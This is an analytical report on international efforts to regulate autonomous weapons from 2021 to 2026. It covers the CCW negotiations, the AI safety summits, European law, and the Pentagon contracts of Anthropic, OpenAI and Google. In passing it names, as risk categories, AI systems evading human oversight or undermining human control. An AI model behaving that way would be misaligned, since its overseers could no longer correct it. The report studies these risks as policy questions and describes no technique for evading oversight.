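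Speakers often talked about control, but they meant soldiers' control over a weapon. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the March session that humans must retain judgement and control in every use of force. The December draft had one provision that people who fear superintelligence would recognise. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates. In September Turkey recorded its understanding that this does not rule out autonomous action within limits a person has already approved. The provision makes sense for an ordinary drone and does not depend on any theory about machines that resist correction.

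Russia was also still telling the hopeful story about machines. At the Preparatory Committee, which met the week after the GGE finished, it spoke of the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons, which it thought could reduce harm under the laws of war. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Watts and Bode found a similar argument in the American papers.

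Austria explained in the same meeting that it wanted negotiations because of rapid technical change, the risk that every country would interpret the law differently, and the joint appeal by the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 25 August that the appeal warned of a "moral red line". Austria did not cite the AI industry's warnings, although company heads were making them that month.

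### The failure of 2021

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, and only they can give the GGE a mandate to negotiate. The conference of 13 to 17 December 2021 was the first real chance to start negotiating a treaty. Many governments and the campaign wanted one. India, Russia and the United States were among the opponents, and the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with the conference's decision, which gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

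Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A second passed by 166 to 3 a year later. These resolutions are not binding, and the UN's member states have not used them to start negotiations outside the CCW. In its third resolution, in 2025, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". More than 150 states supported it, but the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against.

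Support was also growing inside the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states, 39 of them parties to the treaty, announced that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In early September it reached 76, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties (55%). Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure may not be comparable with the others, because a state can support a binding instrument in principle without being ready to negotiate on a particular draft.

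### November 2026

The GGE had reached its own agreement in September by cutting whatever a few governments would not accept. On 3 September Switzerland described the draft as the minimum and warned that more deletions would endanger the whole package. Norway told the chair that he had found a "razor-thin landing zone". More text was cut the next night, but neither country blocked the report. At the Preparatory Committee Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result".

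Much the same happened at the review conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a treaty. Stanciuc, citing Politico and NPR, writes that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates met informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

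The negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 on the Saturday morning. Governments will "elaborate" an international instrument over two years, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Conference president Julien Thöni explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, AFP report in The New Indian Express, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation. According to Politico, the decision does not say whether the instrument will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told the outlet that several supporters of strong rules had softened their positions in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

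Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and it was weaker than the seven states' proposal, though closer to that than to the American one. It went slightly further than the 2021 result, because the parties are now working on an instrument and not just on "possible measures". ABC News reported that Nakamitsu told reporters people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

### Why there was no treaty

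The two conferences took place under the same rule, with several of the same opponents, but in very different circumstances.

| | December 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Opponents of binding rules | India, Russia and the US among others | Russia and the US, with Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to EU diplomats |
| War | Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Ukraine and the Middle East |
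| Warnings of extinction from AI | Mostly among specialists | Front-page news |
| Result | Ten more days of talks in 2022 on possible measures | Two years to "elaborate" an instrument |

The parties refused to open treaty negotiations in both 2021 and 2026, so the refusal can be explained without the war in Ukraine or the extinction warnings. The consensus rule and the opposition of a few military powers are enough. The war probably made Russia less willing to accept limits, and other armies have watched drones transform the fighting. But comparing the two conferences cannot show how much difference the war made, especially since the 2026 delegates also had five more years of drafting behind them.

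The consensus rule explains only part of the outcome. If two thirds of the parties could start negotiations, supporters would need 86 votes, which they might have had if nearly all of the 98 states on the campaign's list belong to the CCW. But Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the resulting treaty. In the 1990s, campaigners unhappy with the CCW's rules won a complete ban on landmines through separate talks, and China, Russia and the United States never joined it. A different rule might have produced a treaty on autonomous weapons sooner, but perhaps not one that covered the Russian drones.

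### Did fear of catastrophe help or hinder?

The GGE met formally for ten days in each year from 2022 to 2026. It might have lost days after 2023 if the warnings had displaced autonomous weapons from the official agenda, or gained them if the warnings had reinforced attention to the issue. In den Bosch did hold many informal consultations between sessions. Meeting time is a rough measure, because the parties usually set it a year ahead and have to pay for it.

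Demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons was building before the 2023 alarm about AI, so that alarm alone does not explain the General Assembly's first resolution on the weapons, in December of that year. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Austria delivered a statement for 70 states calling for international rules on the weapons. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty. The open letter asking for a pause in AI development came out a month later.

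The best evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe reinforce concern about autonomous weapons comes from a speech by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He cited warnings from AI's creators that catastrophic and existential risks might lie ahead, and recommended a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control. That date became a target for campaigners and for the governments that wanted negotiations. The warnings helped to make AI a subject for the Security Council, so they probably gave Guterres a better platform, but he had already been calling for a ban since 2018.

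Catastrophic language could also have hindered the talks by making the weapons seem more valuable to the powers that build them, a concern raised in a 2023 *Nature* editorial. The American and Russian statements here do not support this. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States argued against binding rules in 2021, before the warnings spread, and made a similar case in 2026.

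Under the consensus rule, public alarm can lead to a treaty only if it changes the position of every government that would otherwise object. The number of states ready to negotiate nearly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, whatever the cause, but Russia still stopped them in November.

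## Have AI safety summits and AI laws left weapons out?

The main agreements of all four large AI summits since 2023 leave out autonomous weapons, and the main European AI laws exempt armed forces. But the European exemptions predate the 2023 warnings of extinction, and governments have spent more time on military AI since those warnings than before.

### Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited it mainly to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The organisers chose to focus on the risks of misuse, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and of losing control over advanced systems.

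The organisers admitted leaving out other harms, naming misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They wrote that these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. Autonomous weapons were not among the risks they chose to cover or the harms they left out.

*Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports two interpretations of why the summit covered only civilian AI. One is that the organisers did not want to repeat or compete with discussions elsewhere, including those at the CCW. The other is that policymakers had become more interested in existential risk, and only this one would mean that concern about existential risk had displaced attention to weapons.

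UK officials probably left autonomous weapons to the GGE in Geneva on purpose. The government's summary of its consultations before the summit records that participants named the weapons as a direct threat to life. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, an expert called treaties restricting military AI "an urgent priority". The government later told Parliament that the GGE was the most appropriate forum for the subject. Fear of extinction may have made it easier to leave the weapons out of the summit.

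The summit did discuss weapons that terrorists might make. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), participants in the first session concluded that models like GPT-4 made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. The Current Affairs essay had criticized discussions of AI ethics because their "bad actors" never seem to include the US Department of Defense. The bad actors discussed at Bletchley did not include any country's armed forces.

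On the day governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, a UN General Assembly committee in New York approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Britain voted in favour, and its diplomats there did not have to stop work on weapons for its technology ministry to host the summit. But weapons campaigners missed a chance at Bletchley to address ministers from 28 countries and the heads of the main AI companies. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the summit brought long-term risks to the front of the debate on AI safety.

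A House of Lords committee began an inquiry into AI in weapons in January 2023, before the open letter asking for a pause. It reported a month after the Bletchley summit, and Computer Weekly quoted the committee's complaint that the summit "did not cover defence". A speaker repeated the complaint in the Lords in April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024).

The committee also asked ministers to apply the principles of the summit's Bletchley Declaration, such as human-centred and trustworthy AI, to defence. In the UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the Ministry of Defence replied that the principles were already "well aligned" with its policy, and promised to look at ways of applying them more explicitly. The summit therefore helped scrutiny of military AI a little, since peers could hold the ministry to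 a declaration written about frontier models.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

| Summit | Main theme | Dangers in the main agreement | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier models | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, disinformation, loss of control | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Help for non-state groups making chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | None |
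| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest | Treated only in general terms | A separate declaration on weapons |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | "Potential security aspects" | None |

The Paris summit came closest to dealing with autonomous weapons. France issued a declaration, separate from the main statement, on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons, which about two dozen countries signed. Britain declined to sign the main statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. France had its own reasons to raise the subject, since it has a large defence industry and proposed in Geneva a document with binding and non-binding parts. But the declaration shows that a host country can raise weapons at an AI summit if it wants to.

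By the Delhi summit in February 2026, hosts had largely lost interest in extinction. This makes the summit a rough test of whether talk of extinction had been keeping weapons off the agenda, since its decline should have made room for them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a move away from "AI safety" towards the spread of AI and its benefits for development. The summit's declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, including science, skills and energy efficiency, and mentions neither weapons nor extinction.

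Eighty-seven countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine. Nine days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck the school in Minab. These five countries were unlikely to agree on a paragraph about AI in warfare, so a host who wanted many signatures had good reason not to propose one. India, the host, had also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. These reasons for leaving weapons out would apply even if nobody feared superintelligence.

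### The military exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law yet passed, and it exempts military AI. The dates of its drafts can show whether the warnings of 2023 contributed to that exemption.

| Date | Text | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
| December 2022 | Position of the member states' governments | Activities "concerning military, defence or national security" |
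| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | The same as in the 2021 proposal |
| 2024 | Final Act | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |

The 2023 warnings of AI catastrophe neither created nor widened the EU AI Act's military exemption. The exemption was in the first draft, almost two years before the pause letter. EU governments widened it six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for a new fear of extinction to have shaped the wording, and the final Act largely adopted their version. During the 2023 wave of warnings, Parliament was still defending the narrower exemption.

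The Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military AI. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state alone, which does limit what the EU can do. Lawmakers also considered international law the better framework for the use of lethal force. That leaves the subject to the talks in Geneva, where any one state can block a treaty.

After 2023, lawmakers did address catastrophe. They gave the final Act special duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The preamble lists chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers. The Act still does not cover autonomous weapons. A critic could fairly say that lawmakers found time for catastrophe and not for these weapons, but they did not remove any existing clause on them.

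The exemption matters for two of the three harms. Under the Act, companies that make high-risk civilian systems, such as software for assessing asylum claims, must check their training data for bias, build in automatic logging, and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can resist automation bias. Logs would help an investigator identify who was responsible for a wrongful strike. A warning about automation bias would have been useful to officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. The Act has no rule that would address the third harm, because a law about products does not cover a government's decision to use force.

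The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption a little. If police later use an army's recognition software, the Act applies to it. The Act also covers a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public, even if armed forces use it too. But it does not cover an army's use of the model, which is where Khlaaf and colleagues saw the danger.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty's scope clause excludes "matters relating to national defence". Its negotiators inherited this exclusion from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which uses nearly the same words to exclude defence from all of the organisation's work.

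### Would defence ministries have allowed anything else?

Legal limits cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain has left the EU and its Parliament can pass any law about the country's armed forces. The Lords committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, a much smaller step than passing a law. The committee's wording for fully autonomous weapons was close to the definition that the GGE settled on in 2026.

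The ministry refused because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons. It said this would threaten British defence interests at "the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also argued that a definition based on what a weapon could do might cover systems that commanders never allow to act alone. Fear of AI catastrophe was well known in Whitehall when the ministry wrote this in February 2024, but the ministry did not give it as a reason.

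In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which *Mind the Gap* criticised for overlooking targeting, also told officials to write a separate memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum appeared in October 2024, with a framework that forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. A month later, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions. Fear of catastrophe and support for rules on military AI overlapped most easily on nuclear weapons, where the argument that the two concerns reinforce each other through shared themes is also strongest.

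California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, comes close to covering autonomous weapons. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder if a human did it, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. That could describe an autonomous weapon used on a crowd, but the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". States have little power over the federal armed forces, so a court might have reached the same result without this exclusion.

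The federal proposals of 2026 focus on how powerful AI systems are. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason magazine reported in November. Like the reporting threshold in Biden's order, a ban aimed at the most capable systems would probably not touch cheap drones. Passing such a bill could displace action on autonomous weapons if members of Congress then felt that they had dealt with dangerous AI. So far Congress has banned neither superintelligence nor autonomous weapons.

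### The separate track for military AI

Boulanin writes that for about ten years governments discussed AI and international security almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. In 2023 they added many other topics, including targeting software, disinformation and the misuse of civilian models. Autonomous weapons therefore have a smaller share of a much larger discussion, which does not by itself mean they get less time. The GGE has kept its ten days a year, and governments have added other meetings.

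The first of these was the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,500 people attended, including representatives of 80 governments, while a typical GGE meeting draws roughly 200 people. The idea came from a 2021 decision of the Dutch parliament. The summit took place five weeks before the pause letter, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it.

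Fifty-seven governments endorsed the "call to action" from a summit on military AI. Some campaigners objected that the text focused on the benefits of military AI and avoided autonomous weapons, and that arms companies were displaying their products at the event. So even a summit entirely about military AI could leave these weapons out of its main text. The organisers circulated the text late and counted states as supporters unless they opted out, so the figure of 57 may overstate governments' enthusiasm.

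| REAIM summit | Result |
|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 of 80 governments endorsed the text, including China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 endorsed it, without China, Israel or the United States |
| Nairobi, April 2027 | Planned |

Neither Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* nor Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* links the fall in support to fear of extinction. Hiebert describes it as military powers losing interest. The United States changed its position after a change of president, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI. Hiebert also counts Russia among the countries that refused to sign in Spain, but according to Just Security, the organisers had not invited Russia.

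The same two governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which first voted on military AI in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a second resolution on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The American delegation, which had supported the 2024 version, said the resolution might lead to centralised global control of a critical technology.

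That day the committee also voted on AI in the command systems for nuclear weapons, the military use of AI most likely to kill a large share of humanity. This resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It got 51 fewer votes than the general resolution, though one might expect it to get more if catastrophic danger made governments more willing to act. But it also made stronger demands, urging the nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in control. Many of the countries that abstained were probably reluctant to tell nuclear-armed allies what to do.

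The general resolution led to talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that speakers discussed Maven and other targeting software used in the war with Iran. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. Nobody mentioned escalation in the sampled GGE speeches of 2026. Accidental escalation is closely related to a greater readiness to attack, though not quite the same harm, and delegates in the CCW had said little about either.

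The participants disagreed on what to do. Ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary promise to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. According to Just Security, most states, including China, supported a permanent UN process open to all members. Many states preferred to wait until the CCW decided the GGE's future in November.

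These meetings could compete with the talks on autonomous weapons. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", because small delegations already struggle to follow UN groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. A diplomat who spends three days on military AI in general has three fewer days to prepare amendments to the rolling text. Reluctant governments could also use the broader talks as a reason to postpone the narrower ones. Any time lost this way would go to discussing other military uses of AI, not the risk of extinction.

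The talks on civilian AI have moved further away from weapons. In November 2026 another General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft concerns only non-military uses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Russia presented AI as a technology for everyone's good only days after it had prevented treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' headline on this autumn's resolution about those weapons, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, suggests that support in New York remains as wide as it was in 2023.

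### The Security Council, where speakers raise both

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. Boulanin attributes the meeting partly to ChatGPT and partly to the pause letter, which prompted many opinion columns and interviews about AI's dangers. If that is right, warnings of catastrophe helped bring AI, including military AI, before the UN's most powerful body. Much of the meeting was about the political misuse of generative AI, but speakers also discussed the danger of using AI in nuclear command.

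South Korea organized a much larger debate in September 2025, which ran into a third day. The debate's official description mentions decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapons as well as generative AI. Some speakers at the two meetings talked about both catastrophe and weapons.

| Speaker | Meeting | On catastrophe | On weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general | July 2023 | Cited warnings of existential risk | Asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 |
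| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2023 | Said AI could bring about human extinction | Wanted effective human control of every AI-enabled weapon |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | July 2023 | Warned of misuse to make weapons of mass destruction | Mainly biological weapons |
| Penny Wong, Australian foreign minister | September 2025 | Said AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems challenged humanity's future | Said AI cannot be held accountable and such weapons risk sudden escalation |
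| Turkey's deputy foreign minister | September 2025 | Spoke of disruption in the wrong hands | Wanted human involvement and accountability |

Guterres and Zeng each raised both concerns in one speech. Wong combined them, arguing that machines that bear no responsibility and react without warning could start a war that threatens everyone. That argument includes two of the three harms, the accountability gap and the danger of fighting too readily. Guterres made a similar connection in 2025 when he said, as Klare reports, that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. The third harm, bias in targeting, fits this framing poorly because a weapon that mistakes young men for fighters can kill many people without threatening humanity.

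The Turkish speech was closer to the GGE's language. According to a United Nations transcript, the deputy minister praised AI's accuracy, saying it could help protect civilians, and then listed compliance with international law, human involvement, accountability and reliability as conditions for using it. Governments can want rules for military AI on these grounds without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

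The five speakers show that a person can raise both concerns, but they are too few to show how often people do. Someone could count the speeches in the full three-day debate that mention extinction, autonomous weapons or both, and check whether speakers who raised extinction were less likely than others to mention the weapons. We would expect that pattern if warnings of extinction displaced concern about the weapons.

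Russia objected to the 2023 meeting, questioning whether the Security Council should discuss AI's risks at all, and said the CCW was the right place to discuss AI's military uses. Three years later, Russia used the CCW's consensus rule to stop negotiations on a treaty there.

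## Do the companies that warn of catastrophe limit military use of their AI?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads all signed the 2023 extinction statement, have since 2024 made it easier for armed forces to use their models. Only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and its refusal did not cover software that helps people choose targets.

### How the rules changed

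Google once had the clearest promise to limit military use of its AI. In 2018 its staff protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video that later grew into the Maven targeting system. Google then published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out building "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is to injure people.

In February 2025 Google replaced these principles and dropped the promise. Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika, announced the new version without mentioning weapons. They wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They also announced stronger safeguards against an AI system "deliberately undermining human control". Dropping a rule about weapons while tightening one about loss of control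 looks more like displacement than anything else in the three companies' records. But the reason they gave was rivalry between countries, which a company with no fear of rogue AI could also have given.

OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons, as The Intercept reported. That December it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

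Anthropic's public rules are still strict. Its *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, forbids customers from building or running software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", putting weapons on drones, or using Anthropic's models for battlefield management. But the policy lets Anthropic agree to looser terms with governments. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page from late 2025, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and says the bans on weapons and "malicious cyber operations" remain.

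The Pentagon's terms were looser than the help page suggests. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic may not consider American cyberattacks malicious, but few readers of the page would have guessed that the company permitted them. The terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

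### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

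Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them for permission in real time if it needed an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond the usage rules.

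At a meeting with Dario Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

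Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February but did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He described partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", as vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons would need "don't exist today". He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

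The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Michael had just written a memorandum calling Anthropic a hostile party, yet that same morning he emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

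They did not reach a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post that attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. Six days into the war with Iran, he also promised to keep supplying the armed forces at nominal cost during the transition, so they would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

### What the rivals signed

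OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including a ban on using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its terms were safer than Anthropic's because they did not rely mainly on a usage policy. The criticism was fair, since Anthropic could not enforce its policy.

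The contract is weaker than the red line. It forbids the Pentagon from letting the model "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it bans only what other rules already ban. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand now, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reply in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, given the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court decisions. The contract gives a date for the directive it cites on testing, but not for the rules on human control.

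OpenAI's technical limits are stronger. The model runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance oversee its use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on a computer inside the weapon. This is true of drones like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas. The argument is less convincing for a network in which a model in a data centre picks targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere. Such a network might count as a single weapon under the definition the GGE settled on in September.

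The deal provoked a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Within days, on 2 March, the company responded to public anger with stronger contract wording on the surveillance of Americans, but it announced no change to the clause on weapons.

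Google followed in late April, allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, as quoted by The Next Web, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight. Of the three companies' public military terms, only Google's mention target selection. But legal experts told Nolan that the wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards if they get in the way of a lawful use.

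More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to refuse a deal letting the Pentagon use its AI in classified projects, citing lethal autonomous weapons among the possible harms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the deal "shameful". Google did, however, withdraw in February from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

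| Company | Earlier rule | Terms on autonomous weapons in 2026 | What backs them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban on weapons work, with exceptions for governments | No lethal autonomous warfare, a ban the Pentagon rejected | The contract only |
| OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" until January 2024 | No independent direction of the weapons where other rules require human control | Cloud deployment, filters and cleared staff |
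| Google | Promise not to build weapons until February 2025 | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Very little, since Google must adjust its filters on request |

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI accepted similar terms. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. So three of the four companies whose leaders signed a warning that year accepted the Pentagon's wording, as did three large firms not known for such warnings. Seven companies are too few to prove anything, but among them a leader's fear of catastrophe was a poor predictor of what the company would sign.

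### Two courts, two rulings

The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin set aside that label. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful cybersecurity model.

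The second law, from 2018, is broader. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under this law while it heard the case, because the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. The court upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one.

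Bot Mutiny, a small AI news site, summarises the opinion in detail in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic said it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon would need new versions. Training Claude to behave safely thus became part of the case for treating Anthropic as a risk. But the majority found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

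Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a threat. Hegseth celebrated the ruling online.

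On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, any AI company that tries to keep its models out of autonomous weapons risks the same label.

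### Claude inside Maven

Little is publicly known about how the Pentagon used Claude within Maven. Press reports say that Maven ran on Claude when the war with Iran began, and Amodei said in his February statement that the military uses the model for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said the same about Claude, and that he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the strike on the school in Minab.

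His ignorance is believable, because the court record shows that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. This is also a gap in accountability, because if Claude helped put the school on a target list, Anthropic could not find that out from its own records, and so could not learn what went wrong.

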